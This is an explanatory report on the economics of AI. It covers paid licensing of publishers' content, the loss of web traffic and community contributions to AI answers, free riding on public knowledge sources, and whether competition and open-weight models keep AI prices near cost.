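A June 2026 report for the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopoly, divides the licensing market into three tiers. *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026), by a co-author, summarises the report.

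The top tier consists of publishers that negotiate directly with AI providers. Most are nationally or globally known, and they tend to be best able to sue. A local newspaper may have just as strong a claim, but if it cannot afford a lawyer, it adds little to the damages a provider expects to pay. Class actions such as *Bartz* can address this by letting many small rights holders sue together.

Even top-tier publishers have gained less than they hoped. Publishers with deals used to get noticeably more visitors from AI answers than publishers without them, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last quarter of 2025. By then, the rate at which AI users clicked through to publishers' sites had also fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. Publishers also negotiate without knowing how often AI systems use their articles or how much money that use earns, so they cannot tell the most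 a buyer would pay.

The middle tier is made up of intermediaries, whose number has grown since 2024 from a handful of startups to more than a dozen companies. They help publishers detect and block bots, and offer to collect payments from AI companies. TollBit, one of the largest, says more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its technology. It is unclear how much money has reached those sites, and publishers that sign a contract may not be paid. As far as Kelly knows, the publishers that joined ProRata, another intermediary, had received nothing by September 2026.

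How intermediaries measure use also affects who earns what. TollBit began by charging for each page a bot fetched. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, did the same until July 2026, when it switched to paying only for pages that contribute to an answer. Google and Microsoft are testing schemes similar to Cloudflare's new one. Pachal cites research on 548,000 pages, finding that only about 15 per cent of what ChatGPT retrieves appears in its final answers. At 1 cent a page, a publisher would earn $10 if it were paid for all 1,000 pages that ChatGPT fetched, but about $1.50 if it were paid only for those that appeared in an answer. Another study, of 1.4 million prompts, found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit for background on a topic but rarely cites it, so a forum could earn very little from a scheme that pays by citation.

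Brookings warns that publishers need licence income because AI answers take away their readers, but some of the companies that built those AI products also run the licensing systems. The startups that might offer an alternative depend on venture capital, and a large technology company could buy them.

The bottom tier is everyone else, including local newspapers, publishers in smaller languages, and individual journalists and creators. According to Brookings, they are almost entirely absent from the market. Negotiating a contract would probably cost many of them more than they would be paid.

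Brookings also objects to treating training and retrieval as separate markets. A system can't turn a news story into a readable answer unless its model has already been trained to write, so on this view a publisher that charges only for retrieval has let the provider train on its work for free. This is a reasonable argument about what providers owe, but it doesn't give an individual publisher more bargaining power, because the provider already has a trained model and will keep it whether or not the publisher signs. Publishers would need a court ruling, a collective agreement or a change in the law to get a fee that includes training.

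### What the writers received

People who wrote without a contract generally got nothing. Wikimedia's deals help pay for the servers and staff that volunteers rely on, but the volunteers receive no money, and most never expected any. Reddit's terms let the company license its users' posts, and it has not shared the fees with them. When Reddit went public in 2024, it did invite some of its most active users to buy shares at the offering price.

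Shutterstock passes on part of its AI income to the people whose images it licensed, through a fund it set up in 2022. It already paid contributors a royalty for each ordinary sale, so it knew who they were and how to pay them. Reddit and Wikipedia mostly don't have this information about their contributors.

Freelance journalists who sold all rights in their articles cannot license them to AI providers. Those who kept the AI rights could sell them in principle, but no provider is likely to negotiate over a few dozen articles.

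If an author and publisher split the Anthropic settlement payment equally, the author gets about $1,450 per book after lawyers' fees, compared with less than $100 for a licence at Johns Hopkins University Press. HarperCollins authors could get $2,500, but only if the AI company chose their book and they agreed to the licence. The Anthropic settlement covered every eligible book on the list, including obscure ones.

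### A small share of revenue

The best disclosed annual figures for News Corp, Shutterstock, Reddit, Taylor & Francis and Wiley add up to a little under $400 million. They come from different years between 2023 and 2026, and some include one-off sales, so the total is only a rough guide to what these five companies earn from AI providers in a typical year. The Anthropic settlement was nearly four times this total.

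Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. Its payments to News Corp come to about 0.1 per cent of that, or 2 cents of a $20 subscription. The $400 million would be less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue even if OpenAI had paid all of it, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies paid part.

The true total could be several times higher, because most of the deals on Kelly's list have no public price and other contracts may never have been announced. If OpenAI paid for all 99 deals, and each were as large as its contract with News Corp, it would spend just under $5 billion a year, or about $2 of a $20 subscription. Its real cost is almost certainly far lower, because few sellers are anywhere near as large as News Corp.

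## Does AI use reduce the supply of new knowledge?

AI providers have paid little for the text they already hold, and copying it has not used it up. But knowledge goes out of date, so the supply of useful knowledge can still shrink if people stop adding to it. For example, an article about a medicine loses value when doctors discover a new side effect, unless somebody updates it.

Most websites depend on visitors for this upkeep. Visitors see advertisements, subscribe or donate, and a few become contributors. Suppose a reference site gets a million visits a month, one visit in 1,000 leads to a $10 donation, and one in 10,000 brings in a new editor. The site receives $10,000 and gains 100 editors a month. If AI answers replace a fifth of the visits, it receives $8,000 and gains 80 editors. AI companies' crawlers, the programs that download web pages, may also raise its hosting bill. The existing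 articles remain, but the site has less money and fewer people to produce new ones.

There is good evidence that AI answers reduce visits to some sites, and fairly good evidence that people ask fewer questions on Stack Overflow because of AI. There is little sign so far of a similar fall elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured AI's effect on new knowledge as a whole.

### The paradox of reuse

When another service reuses a site's content, fewer people may visit the site, and its content may get worse. That would also harm the service that relies on the content. Researchers call this problem the paradox of reuse.

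Vincent and Pham date one version of the worry to 2015, when Google had begun showing answers from Wikipedia above its search results without crediting it. The remedy was fairly simple: restore the credit and the link. The first chatbots brought the problem back because they answered without links. Many chatbots now search the web and cite the pages they use.

A link does not solve the whole problem. Vincent and Pham point out that a chatbot competes for people's attention, so it could draw readers away from a site even if it had never used that site's content. A link also brings in visitors only if people click on it. According to Koebler (2026), in *‘Doom Loop’*, an OpenAI engineer testified in the New York Times lawsuit that "no matter how prominently we show the links, users won't click".

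### Visits to the original sites

Earlier services that reused content from other sites often helped those sites. Google News shows headlines that link to the full stories, and when it was unavailable in Spain, Spanish publishers lost traffic. AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google puts above its search results, may work differently because they can leave the reader with no reason to click.

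*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) gives the best estimate of the summaries' effect. Google made its AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. The study compares visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with those to the German versions of the same articles, then repeats the comparison with French. If an eruption makes people everywhere curious about volcanoes, both versions gain readers, so the comparison removes most of the effect of such events.

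After the launch, search traffic to the English articles fell by 5.45 per cent relative to the German ones and by 4.82 per cent relative to the French ones. That is about 100 million fewer visits a month. Wikipedia has no advertising, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that a commercial site with the same drop in traffic would lose between $11 million and $37 million a year.

This estimate is causal if English traffic would otherwise have followed the same path as German and French traffic, as it roughly did before May 2024. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A similar comparison with Japanese articles found a fall of 16.5 per cent, though over a shorter period and with a less similar readership. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites about 15 per cent, apparently from an earlier version of the same study.

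The effect on people who saw AI Overviews was probably larger than 5 per cent. Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if all the lost visits were American, search visits from there fell by about 13 per cent. Google showed an overview for only some of those searches, so the fall among people who saw one would be larger still.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked individual users and found that they clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1 per cent of visits. These figures do not prove that the overviews caused the difference, because Google chooses which searches get one. Someone who asks for the height of a mountain, for example, may not need to visit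 a website anyway. But a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite, found that AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks.

AI probably contributed to recent falls in visits to Wikimedia and publishers' sites, but the figures for these falls do not separate its effect from other changes in how people use the web. After improving its bot detection, Wikimedia reported that page views by people had fallen by 8 per cent. Digiday reported that a trade body for publishers surveyed its members over eight weeks of 2025 and found that visits from Google search were down by a median of 10 per cent on the year before. The fall was 7 per cent for news brands and 14 per cent for others.

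Reuse can also help a site. Another study found that AI Overviews raised the number of comments in Reddit communities by 12 per cent, with no detectable change in posts. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Reddit benefited because the overviews often cite it, whereas it had seldom ranked among the top search results. Wikipedia already ranked near the top, so it had less to gain from citations and more visits to lose.

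### The Microsoft documents

On 17 September 2026, the news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft refiled a brief with most of its redactions removed. It includes Microsoft's own comparison of ordinary Bing search with its chatbot, Bing Chat, now called Copilot. *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that chatbot users clicked through to New York Times sites 87 to 93 per cent less often than Bing search users. The drop was 83 to 91 per cent for the Daily News group of newspapers, and 51 to 94 per cent for sites owned by Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag.

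These are falls in the click rate, not in publishers' total traffic. Suppose 1,000 questions on Bing produce 100 clicks to news sites, and 1,000 questions to the chatbot produce 10. The click rate is 90 per cent lower. But in a Microsoft survey that the brief also cites, only 37.2 per cent of Copilot users said they would otherwise have used web search. If the same share applies to their questions, about 370 of the 1,000 would have gone to a search engine and produced 37 clicks. Subtracting the chatbot's 10 clicks, publishers would lose 27 rather than 90. They would lose more if some of the other users would have gone straight to a newspaper's site.

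The brief also quotes an internal Microsoft document warning that a "doom loop" is already under way and would damage the whole web and make the company's own models worse. Another Microsoft document calls large language models "a product that destroys its supply chain". Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that AI products were already "largely substitutive" and would become more so.

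These remarks deserve some weight because people inside the companies had little reason to exaggerate the harm their own products did. But the publishers' lawyers selected the remarks, which are opinions and predictions, not measurements of how much less people now write, and do not necessarily represent company policy. The most widely repeated one came from Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, who called AI training perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". Constantin (2026), in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*, points out that Hecht is a research scientist, not the chief executive.

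OpenAI replies that the publishers could have blocked its browsing program. According to PPC Land, the company announced in March 2023 that the program would obey robots.txt, a file where a website lists the crawlers it does not want. Two lines in that file would have blocked it. This is a fair point about OpenAI, but Brookings argues that publishers cannot keep their work out of Google's AI answers without also becoming harder to find in ordinary search.

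### The cost of crawlers

Blocking crawlers also saves money. Khattar and Kostakis report that bots generate most of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic. Bots cost more to serve than readers because readers mostly want the same popular pages, which a site can store on servers near them. A crawler that downloads everything also requests pages that hardly anyone reads, and the site has to fetch those from its main data centres. Money spent on the extra bandwidth is not available for work that would help editors.

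Search engines have always crawled websites, but they sent readers in return. According to Cloudflare figures cited in the publishers' brief, Google crawled about two pages for every visitor it sent in 2015 and 18 by June 2025, when OpenAI crawled 1,500. If one visit in 1,000 leads to a $10 donation, as at the imaginary reference site, OpenAI would crawl 1.5 million pages for each donation from a visitor it sent.

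### Questions and contributions

Fewer visits reduce the supply of knowledge only if people also contribute less. Stack Overflow is the clearest case. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared it with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was likely to have less effect. After ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6 per cent relative to the others. The paper's published version estimated a fall of 25 per cent, and a separate study an average fall of 14 per cent.

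Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) question such estimates in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. Online communities grow and shrink at different rates for many reasons, and researchers may mistake these differences for an effect of AI. To see how large this error could be, Ibrahim and Zaki pretended that ChatGPT had come out on each of 66 earlier dates and compared Reddit communities before and after each one. They often found "effects" as large as those other researchers had published.

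They then compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby ones, compared with the same months a year earlier. The results rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. There did not seem to be enough AI-written posts to hide a decline as large as the 8.3 per cent reported in another study of Reddit. Posts fell by 18.3 per cent in communities for casual curiosity, such as one that explains things in simple terms, but those communities had already been shrinking by about 18 per cent a year.

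This is good evidence that people did not immediately stop asking one another for help, but the main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI and the models were much weaker. The criticism also makes the early estimates for Stack Overflow less reliable, though it is unlikely to explain the later decline there. Vincent and Pham cite figures showing that new questions fell by about 78 per cent in the year to late 2025. This is a trend, not a causal estimate, but the fall is much larger than ordinary drift of 18 per cent a year would produce.

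Losing questions may do little harm if the site had already answered them many times. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT's release to 7 per cent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Easy questions declined mostly on topics the site already covered well, where models had plenty of text to learn from. The share of questions about using OpenAI's software grew almost 19-fold, so people still seem to ask in public about things too new for models to know well.

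A larger share of advanced questions does not mean that people post more of them. If Python questions fell by 78 per cent in the last year alone, 100 questions, including 15 advanced ones, became at most 22, including about 12 advanced ones. The loss of basic questions may also matter later, because some beginners who ask an easy question stay and learn enough to answer hard ones.

The evidence for Wikipedia is weaker. One study found that after ChatGPT's release, articles resembling its answers lost more readers than other articles did, but it found less evidence of a drop in editing. Earlier research suggests that Wikipedia's contributors write more when they have a larger audience, so editing could still decline as readership falls. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not test whether editing declined.

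### Will self-interest make providers pay?

Brookings argues that AI companies have a direct interest in sustaining their sources, because a model that answers questions about current events needs somebody to report them. It cites a European Parliament study for the claim that creators tend to produce less when they discover that AI companies have used their work without paying. This interest may not be enough to make providers pay voluntarily, because a provider that helps to sustain a public source also helps rivals that can use it.

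Suppose four providers can each spend $10 million a year to sustain a public source. Each contribution makes the source worth $6 million more to every provider, including those that paid nothing. A single contribution therefore creates $24 million of value, but a provider that contributes alone gets only $6 million of it and loses $4 million. If all four contribute, each receives $24 million of value and gains $14 million after subtracting what it spent.

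| Other providers that contribute | Result if this provider contributes | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$4 million | $0 |
| One | $2 million | $6 million |
| Two | $8 million | $12 million |
| Three | $14 million | $18 million |

Each provider is $4 million better off if it does not contribute, whatever the others do, a problem economists call free riding. If all four follow their own interest, nobody contributes and each gains nothing, although each could have gained $14 million if all had contributed.

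Free riding on shared resources is older than AI. Much of the internet depends on OpenSSL, a piece of open-source security software, but in 2014 the project was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Khattar and Kostakis write that even the discovery that year of Heartbleed, a serious bug in the software, led only to short bursts of emergency funding.

A provider has more reason to pay for knowledge when rivals can't share the benefit. If it buys access to a newspaper's paywalled articles, rivals that don't pay can't use them, at least lawfully. This helps explain why providers sign licensing deals with large publishers. Similarly, only providers that pay Wikimedia get the fast delivery it sells. Neither kind of deal pays volunteers to write new articles.

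If two of the four providers merged, each contribution would be worth $12 million to the combined company, which would gain $2 million by contributing even if nobody else did. Competition between providers may therefore keep prices low for users while making it harder to fund the sources that AI relies on.

The providers could instead agree that each will pay as long as the others do. This would be hard to sustain because nobody could check who had paid while most contracts are secret, and a newcomer could use the source without joining. A compulsory levy on heavy users would avoid this problem.

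Providers may also come to need the public sources less. Vincent and Pham note that models have kept improving despite Stack Overflow's decline, partly because coding agents now give providers detailed records of how people solve problems. If such records can replace a public forum, providers have no reason to save the forum, although its loss would still hurt programmers who want a free public record. The Microsoft documents are also a warning, because the company sold the chatbot even though people there predicted harm to its own models.

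### What AI gives back

AI also helps people produce knowledge. Programmers use it to write open-source software and fix bugs, and researchers who are not fluent in English use it to write clearer papers. Mathematicians use it to prove theorems. Once someone publishes a proof, anyone can build on the result.

Vincent and Pham think the total effort people put into solving problems may even be rising. Most visitors to Stack Overflow only read it, whereas almost everyone who uses a coding agent creates a record that could help others. Some of these people would never have contributed to a public site. But the public record grows only if users publish what they learn. If people solve three times as many problems as before but publish a tenth of the solutions instead of a third, the number of published solutions falls slightly.

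Publishing more is not always a benefit, because somebody has to check what people submit. AI makes a plausible submission much quicker to produce, but not necessarily quicker to review. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content soon after ChatGPT's release, and Vincent and Pham mention that low-quality AI-written changes to open-source projects may drive contributors away.

A volunteer who maintains free software might have ten hours a week to review proposed changes, at half an hour each. Before AI, 20 changes arrive each week, so the maintainer can review them all and accept the ten good ones. With AI, 60 arrive and 15 are good. The maintainer still has time for only 20 and cannot tell in advance which are good, so on average only five good ones are accepted. People write more good code, but half as much of it reaches the public. If AI also helped the maintainer reject each bad change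 in two minutes, reviewing all 60 would take nine hours, and all 15 good ones would be accepted.

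## Will competition keep access to AI cheap?

People get the full benefit of what AI adds to public knowledge only if they can afford to use AI. The argument that access will stay cheap starts from the fact that every provider can train on the open web, so none can charge extra for having done so.

Suppose four providers sell similar subscriptions for $20 a month, and each subscription costs $17 to provide, including development. If one provider cuts its price to $19, it earns $1 less per subscriber but attracts many of its rivals' customers, so the rivals cut their prices too. Each provider then has the same reason to cut to $18, and the price settles near $17. The providers would all earn more if they stayed at $20, but that is hard to maintain among many sellers, and a newcomer that trains on the same text can charge less. Customers can also switch easily, because a program written to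 use one company's model often needs only small changes to use another's.

Open-weight models add to the pressure to lower prices, because any company with suitable computers can download one and sell access to it without having paid for its development. In the example, such a company could charge as little as $12, the running cost.

### A thousandfold fall

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on prices. It uses prices and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account, and records from Microsoft's Azure cloud that show which models firms used. It compares the models' abilities with an index that combines eight tests of skills such as mathematics, science and programming.

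The number of models on OpenRouter grew from 253 to 651 between January and December 2025, and the number of companies and groups making them grew from 43 to 85. The lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report the same fall in price in the 2026 version of their study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which uses only the OpenRouter data.

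Leaders also changed often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 per cent of usage, and none of them had existed in February.

But a falling price does not prove that the price is close to cost. If the cost of an answer falls from 10 cents to 0.01 cents, and the price falls from 20 cents to 0.02 cents, the price has fallen a thousandfold but half of it is still profit. The index may also overstate how good newer models are, since some of them may have been trained on the test questions.

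The market was less crowded than the count of 85 model makers suggests. Only ten of them sold closed models, whose parameters stay secret, and that number had not grown since April. Within a single field such as programming or marketing, usage was about as concentrated as it would be if two or three companies split it equally. OpenRouter's customers may also switch more readily than ChatGPT subscribers, because they are mostly app developers, often at young companies, and have chosen a service that makes switching easy.

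### Cheaper models, similar bills

Although the price of a given level of ability fell sharply, the average price developers paid per token hardly changed in 2025. They paid about $1 per million tokens sent to a model and $2 to $4 per million tokens it generated.

The two findings are compatible because customers moved to better models. A law firm might pay $10 per million tokens for the best model available. A year later it could buy the same quality for 10 cents, but it chooses the newest model, which costs $10 and reads contracts more accurately. It pays as much per token as before, although the price of last year's quality has fallen by 99 per cent. On OpenRouter, the median score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

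Whether total spending rises or falls depends on how much more people buy when the price drops, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. Demirer and colleagues estimated it by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. Their preferred figure is 1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 1 per cent sells about 1.11 per cent more tokens and its revenue barely changes.

The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, because some of the customers a host gains by cutting its price come from other hosts and add nothing to total usage. If the market-wide elasticity were 0.8, for example, halving every price would raise usage by 74 per cent and reduce total spending by 13 per cent. That would make it harder for providers to cover their development costs, which do not shrink when prices fall.

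The estimate captures only quick reactions to price changes, but firms may take years to find uses for cheap AI. Their spending has also been growing fast. The Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, reports that firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026.

### Why don't more customers choose open models?

Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with the same score, yet they accounted for only about 25 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. According to the introduction to the 2025 study, their share was consistently below 30 per cent, but the study's detailed figures show a peak of 45 per cent in August, before xAI's cheap closed model for programming became popular.

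Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open models usually matched the best closed ones within three to six months. They estimate that customers would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025, or about 70 per cent of total market spending, if they had switched whenever an open model was cheaper and scored higher than the closed one they chose.

That figure is uncertain because Nagle and Yue scaled it up from OpenRouter, which handles just under 1 per cent of the market. It is also based only on price and test scores. A hospital may pay more for a company it trusts with patients' records, and a software firm may stay with a model because it spent months adapting its product to it. Some buyers avoid Chinese models regardless of price.

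If a closed model costs $20, a comparable open one costs about $2. Part of the $18 difference pays for developing the closed model, part may pay for qualities that tests don't measure, and the rest is rent. Nobody can tell from the prices alone how large each part is.

Other evidence suggests that many customers are fairly loyal. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, nearly all of its early usage came from people who had been using the previous Sonnet, and OpenAI's and Google's models lost very little usage. In the Azure data, slightly more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and at most of the others one model accounted for over 90 per cent of usage. Closed models also tended to keep their launch price, and providers competed mainly by releasing better models at the same price.

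Customers' loyalty to their AI providers has limits, though. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), based on the spending of more than 50,000 businesses, shows Anthropic's share of paying AI customers rising from 16.7 to 30.6 per cent in one quarter. OpenAI's share fell by only 1.6 percentage points, so most of Anthropic's new customers either had not been paying OpenAI or kept paying it as well.

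Competition from open models could also push prices too low. If every provider had to match a host that charges $12, none could fund a new model from subscriptions, and users would depend on companies or governments with another reason to fund one.

### The price cuts of 2026

The makers of closed models cut many of their prices in 2026.

| Month | Product | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| June | Google's entry-level AI subscription | From $7.99 to $4.99 a month |
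| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | From $1 to $0.20 per million tokens sent, and from $6 to $1.20 per million written |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 50 per cent below the previous generation |
| September | Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 20 per cent below Opus 5 |
| October | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 per cent below the previous Terra |

OpenAI made the July cut about a month after announcing Luna. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points to an OpenAI chart showing that Luna at its original price would have compared badly with a model from DeepSeek, which releases open-weight models. Open models can therefore hold down the price of closed models, even for customers who never use open ones.

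OpenAI attributed its September cuts to more efficient ways of running its models, and Anthropic said its new model needed less computing power, according to Открытые системы's *OpenAI и Anthropic резко снизили цены* (2026), a Russian trade report. Analysts cited there gave more weight to competition, because businesses increasingly see the leading models as interchangeable. Both explanations can be right, since lower costs allow a company to cut prices and competition makes it risky not to.

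The cost of completing a task with AI can fall further than the price per token. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半*, a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai, OpenAI reported that this cost fell to about a third on one test with its new Terra model, although the price per token only halved. 吕 also writes that competition from open models has led OpenAI to cut prices more aggressively since 2025, when it reduced the price of output from its o3 model by 80 per cent.

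Some prices rose. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) notes that Meta, which had offered its AI free, began testing plans at $7.99 to $19.99 a month.

Price cuts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by only about 3 per cent. According to the company's stock market filing, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, Anthropic would have taken in about $17.6 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI gained customers partly through what The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) calls "aggressive price cuts".

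### Are AI providers earning rent?

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It spent about $2.10 for every dollar it received. Its margin had improved from −150 per cent in the second quarter to −109 per cent. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese report citing The Wall Street Journal. With that pay included, the loss would be $13.5 billion.

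Anthropic did much better, reporting revenue of $17 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent in the second quarter. That margin also excludes pay in shares, as well as $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Including these costs, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The two companies' revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

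On these figures, neither company as a whole is earning rent. But their accounts combine the business of selling today's models with the cost of building the next ones, so a company can lose money even if each of its models is very profitable.

Suppose a provider spends $1 billion on a model. The next year, that model earns $2 billion above its running costs, but the provider spends $4 billion on a second model and reports a loss of $2 billion. A year later, the second model earns $8 billion, while the provider spends $16 billion on a third and reports a loss of $8 billion. Each finished model has earned twice what it cost, yet the provider's losses keep growing. Whether the provider is earning rent depends on the third model, because if it fails, the earlier profits were partly a reward for taking that risk.

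A provider may be losing money because competition forces it to sell below full cost while it spends heavily to keep up with rivals, or because it is accepting losses now in order to charge more later. Its accounts look much the same in both cases until it raises the price. If a subscription costs $17 a month to provide and the provider charges $14 for two years, it loses $72 per subscriber. If its rivals then give up and it raises the price to $25, it earns $8 a month above cost and recovers the $72 in nine months. The plan fails if rivals return when the price goes up.

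Investors' expectations could be met whether or not access stays cheap. OpenAI has been raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. To earn 7 per cent a year on that amount, investors would eventually need annual profits of about $88 billion, far more than OpenAI's current revenue. The company could earn that with revenue of $880 billion and a 10 per cent margin, which would mean a huge business with fairly modest prices, or with revenue of $220 billion and a 40 per cent margin, which would probably require lasting market power.

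Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Before the company published that total, Kai Williams (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that its annual revenue would have to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for its commitments. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic will still have to pay for much of that computing power, and selling it cheaply will be better than leaving it idle. Users could then pay very low prices for a while, at the investors' expense.

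### Rent paid to chip makers and cloud companies

If AI providers are not keeping the rent, their suppliers may be. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion and reports that close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. OpenAI therefore probably paid Microsoft more than its own revenue that year, which was $13 billion.

Based on Sacra's calculations, Anthropic spent about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. This includes training new models as well as answering customers.

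Much of a supplier's income covers its own costs, such as the chips, buildings and electricity that Microsoft has to pay for. The extra that customers pay when computing power is scarce is a better sign of rent. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that this "currently costs significantly more" than buying on multi-year contracts. If the difference was 25 per cent, Anthropic paid an extra $1 billion, more than its whole operating loss. Not all of that would be rent, because a supplier that leases out computers for a few months risks having them stand idle afterwards.

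The chip makers' profits are stronger evidence. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported an operating profit of about $81 billion on revenue of $130 billion for the year to January 2025, a margin of 62 per cent after that year's research costs. Some of that profit is a return on earlier research and on the risk that the chips might not have sold, but so large a margin very probably includes rent.

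Competition between AI providers cannot remove this rent. If $3 of the $12 running cost is a chip maker's rent, competition will lower the subscription price only to $17, because every provider has to pay the chip maker. The price would fall to $14 only if the chip maker also faced strong rivals. Users can therefore pay more than the real cost of AI even when no AI provider is overcharging them.

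Some AI providers buy computing from their competitors. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, and Google sells its own Gemini models. When Google loses a customer to Anthropic, it may still earn money from the computing used to serve that customer.

### How much do users gain?

Someone who would pay $50 a month for AI but gets it for $20 gains $30, which economists call consumer surplus. Nagle and Yue cite a survey-based 2025 estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that chatbots such as ChatGPT produced $97 billion in consumer surplus. Surveys can measure the value of free services, which sales figures miss, but people sometimes misjudge what they would pay.

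In earlier waves of innovation, customers received most of the gains. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators in US business kept about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. He put their initial share at about 7 per cent, shrinking by about 20 per cent a year as others copied them. At those rates, if an innovation is worth $100 a year, its inventor keeps $7 in the first year and less than $1 in the tenth, and nearly all the rest reaches customers through lower prices and better products.

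AI could follow this pattern. Open models that catch up within six months should wear away a provider's advantage faster than 20 per cent a year. But Nordhaus's 2 per cent is an average over the whole economy, and some innovators kept far more. His data also end before a few internet companies came to dominate search and social media. AI providers may be able to hold on to customers, data and computing power in ways most earlier innovators could not.

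If AI were eventually worth $10 trillion a year, a 2.2 per cent share would still be $220 billion. Nordhaus estimated how innovators and their customers divided the gains, so he did not measure payment to people whose work went into an innovation although no one had hired or asked them.

### Does cheap access help creators?

Competition passes the gains to users and does nothing by itself for creators, which is the main objection to relying on it. Creators benefit from low prices as users, but this benefit has little to do with what they contributed or lost. A freelance writer who values a $20 monthly subscription at $50 gains $30 a month from it. If AI answers also cost her $300 a month in lost commissions, she is $270 a month worse off. Her neighbour, who has never published anything, may gain the same $30 and lose nothing.

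Competition can even discourage providers from paying writers. A provider that gives writers $2 per subscriber has to charge $19 to cover its costs, and customers can go to a rival that charges $17.

A law that made every provider pay the $2 would remove this disadvantage. In a fully competitive market, subscribers would then bear the cost through higher prices. Providers that were earning rent could pay the writers out of it, although they might still try to pass some of the cost on to subscribers.

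## What could let AI providers charge extractive prices?

Competition pushes an AI provider's prices down towards its costs only if customers can switch to an alternative. A provider without close rivals can charge each customer according to what the model is worth to them, which economists call price discrimination.

Suppose a law firm values a model at $100 a month, a student values it at $20, and serving either costs $5. If the provider has to charge everyone the same price, it will charge $100 and earn $95 from the law firm, leaving the student without the model, because charging $20 would earn only $30 from both. If it can charge them $100 and $20 separately, it serves both and earns $110. Both buyers get the model, but neither gains anything, because each pays exactly what it is worth to them.

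Then somebody offers, for $10, an open-weight model worth $70 to the law firm and $15 to the student. The law firm would gain $60 from the open model, so it will buy the closed model only if it gains at least as much from that. The provider can therefore charge the firm at most $40. The student would gain $5 from the open model, so the provider can charge the student at most $15.

| Case | Law firm pays | Student pays | Provider earns | Buyers gain |
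|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price | $100 | No access | $95 | $0 |
| Separate prices | $100 | $20 | $110 | $0 |
| Separate prices, with an open rival | $40 | $15 | $45 | $65 |

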